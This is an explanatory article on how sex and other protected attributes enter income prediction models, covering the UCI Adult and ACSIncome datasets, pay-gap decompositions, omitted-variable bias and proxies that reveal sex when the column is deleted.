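# Sex and other protected attributes as predictors in income models

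## What income models are and how sex gets into them

An income model is a statistical or machine-learning model that estimates what a person earns, or whether they earn more than a fixed amount, from facts such as age, education, occupation and hours of work. Men earn more than women on average in nearly every country that publishes the figures, so sex helps to predict income. Sex is also a protected attribute, meaning a characteristic, like race, on the basis of which the law restricts unequal treatment. A model that takes sex as an input usually estimates a lower income for a woman than for a man with an otherwise identical record. Deleting the sex column can leave much of the gap between estimates for men and women, because they also differ in occupation, hours and family position. These features can act as proxies for sex, meaning that, alone or in combination, they carry much of the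 same information.

The recorded facts are the model's features and the income is its target. In one version of the task, the model estimates the average income Y of people with features x, written E[Y | X = x]. In the other, the developer picks a cut-off c, say $50,000, and the model estimates the probability P(Y > c | X = x) that a person earns more than that, usually predicting "yes" when the probability is above one half. Either way, the developer fits the model to people whose incomes are known and then applies it to others. The cut-off version is simpler to score but discards much of the information about income. With c at $50,000, incomes of $51,000 and $400,000 count as the same, so a pay gap between two people who both earn above the cut-off disappears from the data.

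Credit card issuers use income models because they seldom verify the income applicants report. US rules let them use a statistically sound estimate to check that an applicant can afford the payments, but credit law bars them from using the applicant's sex to make that estimate. In court, experts estimate what an injured or dead person would have earned without the injury or death. Those earnings can never be observed, and a child has no work history, so experts rely on group averages. They have traditionally taken these from separate tables for men and women, a practice California now restricts.

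Employers who check their own pay already know everyone's salary, so they use a model's prediction only as a yardstick. They fit the model to the payroll, with features such as grade, location and years of service, and then see whether women's actual pay falls short of what the model predicts for men with the same features. Economists do the same with whole countries. *Gender pay gap*, from the Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, reports that women in the United States were paid 18.6% less than men on average in 2025, after controls for race and ethnicity, education, age, marital status and state. This is an adjusted pay gap, the difference that remains between men and women with the same recorded characteristics. The raw pay gap is the difference before any controls. How much the two differ depends on the controls. The Institute's controls leave out occupation, so a female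 nurse and a male engineer of the same age and schooling count as comparable.

The remaining users are researchers who test methods for making predictions fairer. They are rarely interested in income itself. It is a convenient prediction target because it differs between groups and governments record it for large samples, along with sex and race.

### Three ways of using sex

"The model does not use sex" can mean several things, and treating them as the same causes much confusion, including legal confusion. Sex here means the attribute as recorded in the data, which in practice is a column with two values.

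An income model may use sex as an input. Someone must then supply a person's sex before the model can estimate their income, and changing that entry can change the estimate.

Developers may also use sex only in training, so that the finished model predicts a person's income without being given their sex. One way to do this is to train with sex as a feature and then average each person's prediction over both sexes, in the same proportions for everyone. Another is to constrain the training so that predictions are similar for men and women.

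Or the developer may leave sex out of the model and use it only to check results, by comparing the predictions for men and women. A model trained and run without the protected attribute is called an unaware model, whether or not its results are checked this way. A direct comparison requires data on each person's sex.

*Retiring Adult*, a 2021 paper by Ding, Hardt and colleagues on the data that fairness researchers use, describes an experiment that uses sex in several ways. The researchers trained a gradient boosted model, which adds up many small decision trees, on survey records from 1994 to predict whether a person's income exceeded a cut-off. They then tried several corrections meant to bring the shares of men and women predicted to be above it closer together. One correction leaves the trained model alone and applies a separate threshold to each group's scores, so it requires each person's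 sex at prediction time. Another retrains the model under a constraint on the difference between the groups. This method requires sex during training but not afterwards, though a developer can also keep sex as a feature. The researchers also needed sex in the test data to measure how well any of the corrections worked, whether or not the model used it.

With the threshold correction, the system would treat a man and a woman with identical records differently even if the underlying model didn't use sex as an input, because the correction uses sex at the last step.

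### The two standard datasets

Much of what researchers know about sex in income models comes from two public American datasets. The older is UCI Adult, released by the UCI Machine Learning Repository in 1996 under the title *Adult*. Barry Becker extracted it from a source listed in its documentation as the 1994 Census database, keeping people over 16 who worked and had an income above $100. It has 48,842 rows, one per person, and 14 attributes. The task is to predict whether a person's annual income exceeds $50,000.

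For 25 years that description was nearly all anyone had, and it didn't identify which of the Census Bureau's surveys Adult came from. Ding and colleagues traced it to the Annual Social and Economic Supplement of the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of about 60,000 households. The supplement gave them more than 400 candidate variables. For each column of Adult, they accepted a candidate only if every row of Adult then had an exact counterpart in the survey file. Thirteen of the 15 columns (the 14 attributes plus income) matched exactly. Their reconstruction has 49,531 rows and, unlike the original, gives income in dollars.

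The 14 attributes amount to fewer than 14 separate facts about each person. One is a survey weight, which describes the sampling more than the person, and two record education, one as a label and the other as a number. The rest are age, type of employer, marital status, occupation in 14 broad groups, relationship within the household, race, sex, capital gains, capital losses, weekly hours and native country. The relationship column has separate values for "Husband" and "Wife", so it reveals the sex of a large share of the married people in the file.

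Adult became a fairness benchmark more or less by accident. The earliest fairness paper Ding and colleagues found that used it is from 2009, and its authors chose the dataset partly because it included sex and race. By 2021, more than 300 other papers on algorithmic fairness had used it, and the main software packages in the field included it as a standard example.

The dataset's $50,000 cut-off is nearly twice the 1994 median income of $26,000. About 24% of people had incomes above the cut-off, but only about 11% of women and 12% of Black people did. The file has roughly two men for every woman, which implies that about 30% of men were above it.

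This makes accuracy misleading when comparing women and men. A standard logistic regression, a simple model that turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability, is right for 85% of people in Adult and for 92.7% of the women. The figure for women is high largely because a rule that answered "no" for every woman would already be right about 89% of the time. The regression improves on that by less than four points. For men, its accuracy works out to about 81%, against 70% for always answering "no", so the features help considerably more. Ding and colleagues reran their experiments with income cut-offs from $6,000 to $70,000 and found that both the disparities and the accuracy lost by removing them depend heavily on the cut-off.

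Their replacement, ACSIncome, comes from the American Community Survey, which is sent to about 3.5 million households a year and is mandatory by law. Its filters are close to Adult's, keeping people over 16 who usually worked at least one hour a week in the past year and had an income of at least $100. For 2018, the year most later work uses, the national file has 1,599,229 rows according to the paper, but 1,664,500 according to *ACSIncome*, the guide to the copy distributed by the open-source fairness project Fairlearn. Published results on "ACSIncome 2018" are therefore not always based on exactly the same people. There are also files for each state and for each year from 2014.

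ACSIncome has ten features: age, class of worker, education, marital status, occupation, place of birth, relationship to the householder, usual weekly hours, sex and race. Occupation has more than 500 codes, compared with 14 groups in Adult, so a model can better separate jobs that pay differently, but also jobs done mostly by men or mostly by women. The relationship column has a single code for "Husband or wife", which removes the most obvious way that Adult's other columns reveal sex. The target is a dollar amount, from $104 to $1,423,000. Researchers can set any cut-off, though most keep $50,000 to compare their results with older work.

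At that cut-off ACSIncome is far better balanced. About 37% of people are above the line, so answering "no" for everyone is right 63.1% of the time. Ding and colleagues got 77.1% accuracy from logistic regression and 79.7% from gradient boosting. Their boosted model was more accurate on the reconstructed Adult, at 86.4%, but improved less on always answering "no".

Neither dataset includes the employer, years of work experience or number of children, which economists who study pay would want. The target is also total personal income, which includes income from investments and pensions as well as pay. Ding and colleagues say explicitly that they offer their data for the study of algorithms, not as research into inequality. The data are good enough for studying how a prediction method treats a difference between groups, but they are much weaker support for a claim about why women earn less.

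### How large the raw pay gap is now

A model fitted to current records will pick up whatever pay gap they contain, and the size of that gap depends on how the statistician defines pay. Eurostat (2026), the EU's statistical office, measures the gap as the difference between men's and women's average gross hourly earnings, as a percentage of men's. The figure covers all employees of firms with ten or more workers, whatever their age or hours. Yanatma (2026), writing for Euronews, gives the latest value as 11.1%, meaning that women earn an average of €88.90 for every €100 men earn. That appears to be the figure for 2024. *Europe Gender Pay Gap*, from the German statistical office Destatis, puts the EU average at 12% for 2023, and *Magyarországon csökkent a nők és a férfiak közötti bérszakadék*, a report in the Hungarian newspaper Népszava, gives a fall of 0.9 percentage points from 2023 to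 2024. The gap varies widely between countries. In 2023 it was 19% in Latvia and 2% in Italy, and in Luxembourg women earned more than men.

American agencies mostly compare median earnings, usually among full-time workers. In the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Usual Weekly Earnings of Wage and Salary Workers -- 2025* (2026), women working full time had median weekly earnings of $1,089 and men $1,326, a ratio of 82.1%. The agency's newest quarterly figures, compiled in USAFacts' *What is the gender pay gap in the US?* (2026), are $1,135 for women and $1,359 for men in the third quarter of 2026, a ratio of about 84%. With part-time workers included, the 2025 ratio drops to 78%.

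The official source for annual pay is the U.S. Census Bureau's *Income in the United States* (2026), which draws on the same survey supplement as UCI Adult. *Amid Rising Costs* (2026), published the same day by Amina Khalique and Sara Estep at the Center for American Progress, reports that women who worked full time all year in 2025 earned 84 cents for every dollar earned by men who did the same. The gap narrowed that year after widening for two years. The previous edition of *Income in the United States* put the ratio at 80.9% for 2024, down from 82.7% for 2023.

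The European 11% and the American 16% are not directly comparable. The European figure is based on average hourly pay and includes part-timers. The American figures use median weekly or annual pay, which widens the gap because full-time men work longer hours than full-time women. The percentage also depends on whose pay is the base. In the third quarter of 2026 American women earned 16% less than men, and men earned 20% more than women. Economists often avoid this choice by using the logarithm of pay, where a difference of 0.01 is one log point, or roughly one per cent. The gap is then 18 log points whichever sex is the base.

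The pay gap in a model's training data depends on how the target defines income. ACSIncome records total annual income for anyone who usually worked at least an hour a week, so its raw gap includes the effect of part-time work, which an hourly measure largely removes. The gap also varies by state. In 2025, women's median weekly earnings were 93% of men's in Vermont and 76% in Oklahoma, according to figures compiled by USAFacts, so a model trained on data from one of those states would start from a very different gap than a model trained on data from the other.

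## How a model learns pay gaps from sex, occupation and parental background

A developer trains an income model by adjusting it until its estimates miss recorded incomes by as little as possible. The usual measure of the miss is squared error, the square of the difference between estimate and income, averaged over everyone in the training data. Write Y for income, X for the features, f(X) for the model's estimate and m(X) for the true average income of people with features X. Then

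E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[(Y − m(X))²] + E[(m(X) − f(X))²].

The term with Y and m(X) measures how much income varies among people with the same features, and the choice of model doesn't affect it. The term with m(X) and f(X) is zero only when the model's estimate equals the average income for every set of features. Training therefore pushes each estimate towards the average recorded income of people with the same features. If sex is a feature, and women earn less on average than men whose other features are the same, the estimate with the smallest error is lower for a woman than for a man who otherwise matches her.

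This formula does not include the reasons for the gap. Three firms could have identical payroll files but different causes of the gap. In the first, managers pay women less for the same work. In the second, the women have fewer years of experience, which the file does not record. In the third, the women work shorter weeks, but the file records only annual pay. The same training procedure produces the same model for all three firms because their data are identical.

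Real models only approximate m(X), though they match it closely when data are plentiful. Many training methods penalise complexity, which can shrink the estimated difference between the sexes when data are scarce. In an ordinary linear regression with a constant and a sex column, the average prediction for each sex exactly equals that sex's average income in the training data, whatever other features the model includes.

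### A running example

An example population has 100 women and 100 men. Sixty of the women and 20 of the men do care work, and everyone else does other work. Log pay, the natural logarithm of hourly pay in dollars, is 3.0, minus 0.10 for women and minus 0.20 for care workers. Nothing else affects pay.

| | Number | Log pay | Hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, other work | 80 | 3.0 | $20.09 |
| Men, care work | 20 | 2.8 | $16.44 |
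| Women, other work | 40 | 2.9 | $18.17 |
| Women, care work | 60 | 2.7 | $14.88 |

Men's average log pay is 0.8 × 3.0 + 0.2 × 2.8 = 2.96. Women's is 0.4 × 2.9 + 0.6 × 2.7 = 2.78. The raw pay gap is 0.18, or 18 log points.

A regression of log pay on sex and occupation recovers the pay rule exactly and makes no errors. Outside care work, it estimates 2.90 ($18.17) for a woman and 3.00 ($20.09) for a man. A regression on sex alone estimates 2.78 for every woman and 2.96 for every man. Both models reproduce the whole raw gap between the average woman and the average man, but the coefficient on sex is 0.10 when occupation is a feature and 0.18 when it isn't.

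### Dividing the gap

Economists have a standard method for dividing a pay gap into a part due to differences in features and a part due to differences in pay for the same features. The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published the idea in 1955 to compare rates in two populations. Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder separately applied it to wages in 1973, and the method is now named after them.

The Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition rests on one hypothetical quantity, the average pay women would get if employers paid them like men with the same features. To find it, an analyst fits a pay model to the men only and applies that model to the women. In the example, men earn 3.0 in other work and 2.8 in care work. With the women's mix of jobs, those rates give an average of 0.4 × 3.0 + 0.6 × 2.8 = 2.88. The gap then splits at that figure:

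0.18 = (2.96 − 2.88) + (2.88 − 2.78) = 0.08 + 0.10.

The 0.08 is the explained part. It arises because 60% of women do care work, compared with 20% of men, and care work pays 0.20 less (0.40 × 0.20 = 0.08). The remaining 0.10 is the unexplained part, which in this example is also the adjusted pay gap, the difference between women's pay and what men in the same jobs earn.

The split between the explained and unexplained parts of the gap can depend on whose pay rates the analyst uses. It doesn't in the example, because care work lowers pay by 0.20 for both men and women. If it lowered women's pay by 0.30 and men's still by 0.20, the raw gap would grow to 0.24. At men's rates, 0.08 of that would be explained and 0.16 unexplained. At women's rates, each part would be 0.12. Both splits are valid, but if the analyst reports only one, the reader can't see that a choice was made.

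The data must also include men comparable to the women. If no man did care work, the data would contain no male rate for it, and the 2.88 would depend on a guess. Statisticians call this requirement overlap. It is harder to meet with more detailed features, because some combinations of job, schooling and experience occur only among women.

### What the two parts can and cannot prove

The unexplained part is the gap that remains after accounting for the recorded features, so adding a column can change it. It does not necessarily measure discrimination, though people often read it that way. Suppose the women in each job had five years' less experience than the men there, and each year raised log pay by 0.02. Adding experience to the model would remove the entire 0.10. An omitted column can also hide discrimination. If the women in each job had better qualifications than the men, worth 0.03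 in log pay, and the file had no column for qualifications, the gap between equally qualified people would be 0.13.

Many researchers have had to use potential experience, a rough measure that ignores time out of work, in place of actual work experience. *Estimating Wage Disparities Using Foundation Models* (Vafa, Athey and Blei, 2024) cites earlier research in which potential experience explains less of the pay gap than actual years of work. The timing of those years also explains a substantial part of the gap.

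The opposite mistake is to treat the explained part as innocent. In the example it comes entirely from occupation, and occupation is a mediator, a variable through which sex may affect pay. Sex can influence which job a person gets, and the job then influences pay. Comparing men and women within the same occupation removes everything that happens along that path. If employers turn women away from better-paid work, the 0.08 is a result of discrimination in hiring. If the women prefer care work and would turn down the alternatives, it isn't. The payroll file is the same in both cases. (In American pay litigation, lawyers call a control variable that the employer's own discrimination may have shaped a "tainted" variable.)

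Selection into jobs can also distort the unexplained part of the pay gap. If the 40 women outside care work had to be better than their male colleagues to get hired, a comparison within that occupation is between stronger women and average men, so it understates the penalty.

Whether to control for occupation depends on what the estimate is for. An employer who wants to know whether women and men get equal pay for the same job needs the 0.10 gap, which controls for occupation. A court expert who estimates the lost earnings of an injured girl can't know her future occupation. If the expert used tables of average earnings for women, the estimate would include the full 0.18 gap, including any part that comes from barriers to better-paid work.

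### Pay in occupations that women enter

Pay in care work, which the argument so far has taken as given, might be low because women do the work. In the United States, occupations with a larger share of women pay less even after controls for education and skill. *Occupational Feminization and Pay* (Levanon, England and Allison, 2009) contrasts two explanations. According to the devaluation view, employers value work less when women do it, so a rising share of women lowers the pay. According to the queuing view, employers prefer men and the better-paid occupations can attract them, which leaves women with the jobs that already paid badly. Data from a single year fit both explanations, so telling them apart requires data that follow occupations or people over time.

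German reunification created something close to an experiment on how the share of women in an occupation affects its pay. East German women were more likely to have jobs than West German women, and they worked in different occupations. When the Wall fell, the potential supply of female workers therefore rose more in some West German occupations than in others. *Does the Gender Composition of an Occupation Affect Wages?*, a study presented at the Norwegian School of Economics, uses that difference to isolate changes in the share of women that weren't caused by the occupation's pay. A larger share of women lowered wages for both men and women in the occupation, which fits devaluation. Studies of this kind have to rule out the simpler explanation that an inflow of workers can lower wages whatever their sex.

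Another approach is to follow people who change jobs, so that their fixed traits, such as ability, cancel out of the comparison. Murphy and Oesch did this with panel surveys from Britain, Germany and Switzerland covering the 1990s and 2000s. In Britain, moving from an occupation with only men to one with only women lowered a worker's earnings by 13%. However, people choose when to move, and some may accept lower pay for shorter or more regular hours.

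Mandel's *A Second Look at the Process of Occupational Feminization and Pay Reduction* found that the link between an American occupation's share of women and its pay weakened between 1960 and 2015, until it was no longer statistically significant. But the link grew stronger over the same period when education was held constant. Women had moved into occupations that require a lot of schooling, and the high pay there masked a growing penalty. An income model that includes education can therefore learn a penalty for jobs done mostly by women, even where average pay in those jobs looks normal.

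If devaluation accounts for the whole 0.20 pay penalty for care work in the running example, ending it would raise women's average log pay by 0.12 and men's by 0.04. The gap would narrow by 0.08, which is all of the explained part. Devaluation would also have lowered the pay of the 20 men in care work, which a comparison of men and women within care work would not reveal.

### Adding whole careers to the model

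If missing variables inflate the unexplained part of a pay gap, richer data should shrink it, and Vafa and colleagues tested by how much. Standard wage studies summarise a career in a few numbers, such as years of full-time and part-time work, and sort current jobs into 20 or 30 groups. Two people with the same totals may have held very different sequences of jobs. But the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with career length, and surveys are far too small to estimate the average wage for each one.

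Their solution was a foundation model, which is first trained on a very large dataset for a general task and then adjusted, or fine-tuned, on a smaller one. The model, CAREER, learned to predict a worker's next job from about 24 million online résumés, and in the process learned to compress a job history into a short list of numbers. The researchers then fine-tuned it on the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a survey that has followed American families since 1968. From the 1990 to 2019 surveys, they kept employees aged 25 to 64 who had worked at least 26 weeks and were not in farming or the military. Each job history lists the person's occupation, in one of 330 categories, or their status when out of work.

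When fine-tuned to predict wages, CAREER accounted for 51.5% of the variation in log wages in data kept out of training, compared with 42.8% for a standard regression. Job histories differ between men and women in ways that the usual summaries leave out, so CAREER's advantage over the regression was much larger for predicting sex. On a scale where 0 means no better than guessing from the overall proportions and 1 means perfect, the regression scored 0.14 and CAREER scored 0.51.

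That is a problem for anyone using such a model to measure a pay gap. Compressing a history discards details, and training for accuracy keeps mainly those that noticeably improve wage predictions. A discarded detail that matters little for accuracy can still matter for the gap if it is related to both wages and sex. The researchers derived an exact formula for the resulting bias. Compression introduces one error into each worker's expected wage and another into a quantity based on the odds that someone with that worker's history is a woman. The bias is the average product of these two errors across workers. It disappears when the discarded information about wages is unrelated to sex. In an extreme case from the running example, a model that discards occupation gives an unexplained gap of 0.18 instead of 0.10.

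Three methods of fine-tuning are meant to reduce this bias. One trains the model to predict wages and sex together, another alternates between the two tasks, and the third directly targets the difference between men's and women's expected wages. All three were tested on real job histories with simulated sexes and wages, so the true gap was known, and all three came closer to it than ordinary fine-tuning did. On the real survey, the versions trained on both tasks explained 46.8% and 50.3% of the variation in wages, somewhat less than the ordinary version. The most accurate income model is therefore not necessarily the best one for dividing a pay gap.

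In the survey, women's wages were 77.5% of men's before any adjustment. Adjusting for the usual summaries, including education, experience, industry and broad occupation, raised the ratio to 88.6%. With full histories it rose to between 90.4% and 93.4%, depending on the fine-tuning method, which left a gap of 6.6 to 9.6 percentage points unexplained. The highest ratio came from the method that targets the wage difference directly, which also did best on the researchers' own check of the estimates. To ensure overlap between men's and women's histories, the researchers dropped anyone whose history gave an estimated probability of being a woman below 1% or above 99%.

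The standard controls miss some differences in work history. For example, managers who used to be computer scientists or engineering technicians earn more than other managers, and 83% of them are men. They may have different skills, or they may do a different job, since the survey has no code for engineering managers. In the 2014–2019 surveys, job histories explained almost none of the pay gap among workers aged 25 to 34 and more of it among older workers.

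A full job history is still a mediator, and a much more detailed one than current occupation, because sex comes before every job in a career and may have influenced each of them. Comparing men and women with the same history doesn't show whether women had the same chance as men to become computer scientists and then managers. Vafa and colleagues suggest that policies on career paths are needed if differences in history explain the gap, and policies on bargaining and wage setting if the gap is unexplained.

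### Parental background

Economists who study inequality of opportunity leave mediators out of their models. They want to know how much of a person's income depends on things the person never chose, so they predict income from those things alone. The approach goes back to the economist John Roemer, who in 1998 divided the causes of income into circumstances, for which nobody can hold a person responsible, and effort, which the person controls. Sex, race and parents' social position are typical circumstances. The models exclude a person's own education and occupation, so any influence parents have on income through them counts as part of the effect of circumstances.

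Brunori, Hufe and Mahler built such models for 31 European countries in *The roots of inequality* (2023), using data on people aged 30 to 60 from a 2011 survey of living conditions. The features include sex, country of birth, and each parent's education, employment and occupation. Most of the other features describe the household when the person was 14, such as the number of children and whether the family owned its home. They replaced each person's income with the model's prediction and measured the inequality among the predictions. If circumstances had no bearing on income, everyone would get the same prediction and this inequality would be zero.

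The estimate of unequal opportunity depends on how well the model fits. A model that is too simple misses real differences and gives too low an estimate, while one that is too complex fits chance differences in the sample and gives too high an estimate. Sorting people into every possible combination of circumstances soon becomes impractical, since ten circumstances with three values each give 59,049 groups. The researchers therefore used regression trees, which split the sample into groups by one circumstance at a time. Their trees split only when a statistical test finds a significant association between a circumstance and income. They also used forests, which average 200 trees, each grown on a random selection of about 60% of the sample, with a random subset of circumstances available at each split.

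Forests were best at predicting the incomes of people outside the training data. A conventional regression's prediction error was 7.8% higher on average, and the regression gave a higher estimate of unequal opportunity than the forest in 21 of the 31 countries. The regression's estimates for Sweden and the Netherlands were similar to those for Germany and France, while the forests' estimates clearly differed between the two pairs.

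The researchers measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and 1 when one person has all of it. In Denmark the coefficient was 0.227 for actual incomes and about 0.02 for the forest's predictions, so circumstances account for roughly a tenth of inequality. The share is a little over a quarter in Germany and about two fifths in Bulgaria. These shares are rough, because Gini coefficients don't divide neatly into parts. They are also closer to minimums than to best guesses, because no survey covers every relevant circumstance and the influence of the missing ones is counted as unexplained.

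The figures provide little information about the effect of sex because the outcome is household income after tax, adjusted for household size. A husband and wife are therefore assigned the same income, however different their pay. For this reason, Brunori and colleagues left sex out of the conventional models they used for comparison.

Treating predictable income differences as unequal opportunity requires a moral assumption as well as a statistical one. A surgeon's daughter may earn more because she studied harder, and she may have studied harder because her parents expected it. Under this method, that extra income counts as a product of her circumstances. Someone who thinks parents may legitimately pass on ambition will find the estimate too high, even if the predictions are perfect. Roemer left the choice of which circumstances to include to politics. Brunori and colleagues, for example,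 exclude age because differences between age groups even out over a lifetime.

In the running example, with sex as the only circumstance, this approach predicts 2.78 for women and 2.96 for men. It counts the whole 0.18 gap as unequal opportunity, including the 0.08 for occupation.

### Pay gaps by class origin in the same job

Parental background predicts pay even among people in similar positions. *The Class Ceiling In The United States* (Laurison and Friedman, 2024) found that, among people in high-status professional and managerial occupations, those from working-class families earned almost $20,000 a year less than those from privileged ones. Adjusting for education, race and other predictors of earnings reduced the gap to about $11,700. The gap was largest among White people, so it doesn't just reflect racial pay differences. In Britain, *The Class Pay Gap In Higher Professional And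 Managerial Occupations* (Laurison and Friedman, 2016) found a gap of up to £7,350 a year, partly because people from working-class families more often worked in smaller firms and outside London.

A more recent figure for the British class pay gap is £6,287 a year, or 12%, between professionals from working-class and more privileged backgrounds in the same occupation. *Class pay gap* (Moss, 2024), an article in the trade magazine Personnel Today, reports this figure from research commissioned by the Social Mobility Foundation, a charity that campaigns on the issue.

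The most detailed evidence comes from England. *The Long Shadow* (Diniz, Egyei and colleagues, 2026) uses linked school, university and tax records to follow 520,000 graduates born between 1986 and 1989. It compares those who were eligible for free school meals at 16, its marker of deep poverty, with the rest. Ten years after graduation, the graduates from poor homes earned 13% less. The gap was 7% among people with the same subject, university and class of degree, and 5%, or more than £2,800 a year, among those who also lived in the same region and worked for the same employer.

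The records don't include working hours, so some of that 5% may reflect shorter weeks, and two people with the same employer may do different jobs. The part explained by degrees is ambiguous in the same way as occupation in the running example, because childhood poverty affects who gets into a selective university. The change over time is more informative. Soon after graduation, about 3 points of the gap came from poorer graduates working for lower-paying employers, and over ten years that shrank to 1 point as they moved to better-paying ones. The 5% gap between people with the same degree and employer didn't shrink, though one might expect work history to matter more than background by then.

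Most income models have no column for parents' jobs or childhood poverty, and neither UCI Adult nor ACSIncome includes one. The pay gap still enters these models through education and occupation. For example, a model of English graduates' pay might include degree and employer but not childhood poverty. Its estimates for graduates from poor homes would be lower on average, because their degrees and employers differ from those of other graduates. But Diniz and colleagues count only 7% of graduates as eligible for free school meals, so the average pay for a given degree and employer mostly reflects everyone else, and the estimates for graduates from poor homes would still be nearly 5% too high.

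### Accurate averages and individual people

An employer or lender who uses sex to estimate someone's income practises statistical discrimination, which means judging a person partly by their group's average because information about the person is incomplete. Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow developed the theory in the early 1970s to explain why employers without prejudice might still treat equally able applicants differently.

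The mechanism is a weighted average. Suppose an interviewer forms an impression s of what an applicant could earn, with reliability r between 0 and 1. If impressions are equally reliable for men and women, and both sexes vary equally around their averages, the best estimate is

r × s + (1 − r) × group average.

Sex affects the estimate more when the interviewer knows less about the person. With the averages from the running example and a reliability of 0.5, a woman and a man who both make an impression of 2.90 get estimates of 2.84 and 2.93, a difference of 0.09. At a reliability of 0.9, the difference is 0.018.

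The argument for using the group average is that it reduces error. Without any features, the best estimate for everyone in the running example is 2.87, with a mean squared error of 0.0161. Using sex alone roughly halves the error, to 0.0080. This argument holds only while the average is correct for the people being assessed. A firm in Vermont that relied on figures from Oklahoma would assume a much larger gap than its applicants have.

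The sex-only model's estimate of 2.78 is the correct average for women, but no woman in the example earns that. The estimate is 0.08 too high for the 60 in care work and 0.12 too low for the 40 in other work, and these errors cancel out in the average. The model also ranks the 40 women below the 20 men in care work, although the women earn more. A lender who relied on it would offer more credit to a man earning $16.44 an hour than to a woman earning $18.17.

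Defenders of using sex as a predictor can reply that every model generalises, and that few people object to estimates based on age or schooling, which misjudge individuals in the same way. One answer is that errors based on sex repeatedly affect the same people. The lender, the employer and the court all underestimate the income of a woman whose job pays unusually well for her sex, and she can do nothing about how her sex is recorded.

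More information about each person reduces such mistakes, and in the running example a model with both sex and occupation makes none. It still estimates 0.10 less for a woman than for a man in the same job. If that difference comes from a missing feature such as experience, adding the feature will remove it. If it comes from employers paying women less, adding more detail about the women won't remove it, because the estimates are already correct. An employer who uses the model to set starting salaries will offer a man hired outside care work $20.09 an hour and a woman $18.17. Both salaries will go into next year's payroll file, and a model trained on that file will fit them perfectly.

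## Why the gap remains when sex is left out

Suppose the employer deletes the sex column and retrains the model on occupation alone. The estimate with the smallest error for each person is then the average log pay in that person's occupation. The 80 care workers (60 women at 2.7 and 20 men at 2.8) average 2.725, and the 120 others (40 women at 2.9 and 80 men at 3.0) average 2.967. The model's coefficient on care work is the difference, −0.242, although care work lowers a person's log pay by only 0.20.

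The extra 0.042 comes from women's lower pay within each job. Women make up 75% of care workers but only a third of the others, so more of the care workers are paid 0.10 less:

−0.20 + (−0.10) × (0.75 − 0.333) = −0.242.

Statisticians call this shift omitted-variable bias. In a linear regression with one feature x, leaving out an attribute s whose true coefficient is β moves the coefficient on x by

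β × Cov(x, s) / Var(x).

The fraction is the slope from a regression of s on x. When x is a yes-or-no column such as care work, the slope is the difference in the share of women between the two groups, here 0.417. Žliobaitė (2017), in *Fairness-aware machine learning*, applies the formula to a salary model and points out that more data won't remove the bias. The bias disappears only if β is zero or x and s are uncorrelated.

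The coefficient can also move the other way. The textbook *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) explains that the direction depends on the signs of the two factors. If more women than men on the payroll had degrees, leaving sex out of the model would make a degree look less valuable than it is, because people with degrees would more often be paid the lower rate for women.

| | Actual log pay | Estimate without sex | Error |
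|---|---|---|---|
| Men, other work | 3.0 | 2.967 | −0.033 |
| Men, care work | 2.8 | 2.725 | −0.075 |
| Women, other work | 2.9 | 2.967 | +0.067 |
| Women, care work | 2.7 | 2.725 | +0.025 |

Without sex as an input, the average estimate is 2.822 for women and 2.918 for men, a gap of 0.097. This is just over half the raw gap of 0.18, but more than the 0.08 due to occupation. The other 0.017 is part of the women's pay penalty, which the care-work coefficient now includes. On average, the estimates are 0.042 too high for women and 0.042 too low for men. The model underestimates pay most for the 20 men in care work. They earn $16.44 an hour, but the model estimates $15.26 because it averages the women's lower pay across everyone in the job.

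### How much of the penalty comes back

The same thing happens in models that are far more flexible than a linear regression. Suppose women earn d less than men with the same features x, and write g(x) for the men's average pay. Average pay among everyone with those features is then

g(x) − d × P(woman | x),

where P(woman | x) is the share of women among people with features x. An accurate unaware model learns this whole expression. It deducts part of the women's penalty from everyone, in proportion to the chance that a person with that record is a woman. In the example it deducts 75% of the 0.10 from every care worker and a third of it from everyone else.

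When sex is left out, the predicted gap still includes part of the penalty, equal to d multiplied by the difference between women's and men's average P(woman | x). In the example, those averages are 0.583 and 0.417, so the gap includes a sixth of the 0.10 penalty, or 0.017. The difference is 0 when the features carry no information about sex and 1 when they determine it completely. If d is the same for everyone, the predicted gap therefore lies between the explained part and the raw gap, here between 0.08 and 0.18.

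This limits Žliobaitė's claim that deleting the attribute is likely to amplify discrimination. In the paper's invented example of ten people, monthly salary is 1,000 plus 100 for each year of education, minus 500 for immigrants. A regression on education alone gives 602 plus 128 per year. Because the immigrants average 4 years of education and the natives 6.6, the higher coefficient widens the predicted gap from 260 to about 333. A model that uses ethnicity would predict the full raw gap of 760, so deleting ethnicity cuts the predicted gap by more than half. Deletion amplifies the gap only compared with a model that omits ethnicity but keeps the correct 100 per year of education.

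More detailed features usually make sex easier to infer, as Vafa and colleagues found with full job histories. A model trained on such histories without sex as an input could therefore recover more of any remaining penalty.

### Husbands and wives in UCI Adult

Other columns sometimes reveal sex outright. In Adult, for example, the relationship column includes the values "Husband" and "Wife". In *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, Sharma (2026) counted 19,716 people recorded as husbands, practically all of them men, and 2,331 recorded as wives, of whom 99.9% were women. Together they make up 45% of the file. For these people P(woman | x) is almost exactly 0 or 1, so a flexible model can give them the same estimates with or without a sex column. Computer scientists call this redundant encoding, because the other features already contain the information in the deleted one.

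Deleting the relationship column as well would still leave marital status, which helps predict sex. Among people in the file who are married to a civilian, 89% are men, compared with 67% of the whole file.

### Predicting sex from the other features

A developer can test for redundant encoding by training a second model to predict sex from the income model's features. The usual score is the area under the curve (AUC). For a woman and a man chosen at random, it is the probability that the second model rates the woman as more likely to be a woman, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. In the running example, occupation alone scores 0.70.

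*Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) reports this test on several datasets common in fairness research. A logistic regression predicted sex in UCI Adult with an AUC of 0.935. Race was harder to predict in a census dataset on employment, with an AUC of 0.68.

Checking features one at a time for a link to sex misses combinations that reveal it. Imagine a firm with 100 women and 100 men. Half of the women work full time in the office and the other half work part time in the warehouse. Half of the men work part time in the office and the other half work full time in the warehouse. Women make up half of the office staff and half of the part-timers, so neither location nor hours predicts sex alone, but together they identify everyone's sex. Real data are rarely this clear-cut, but a model with a dozen features can use many combinations.

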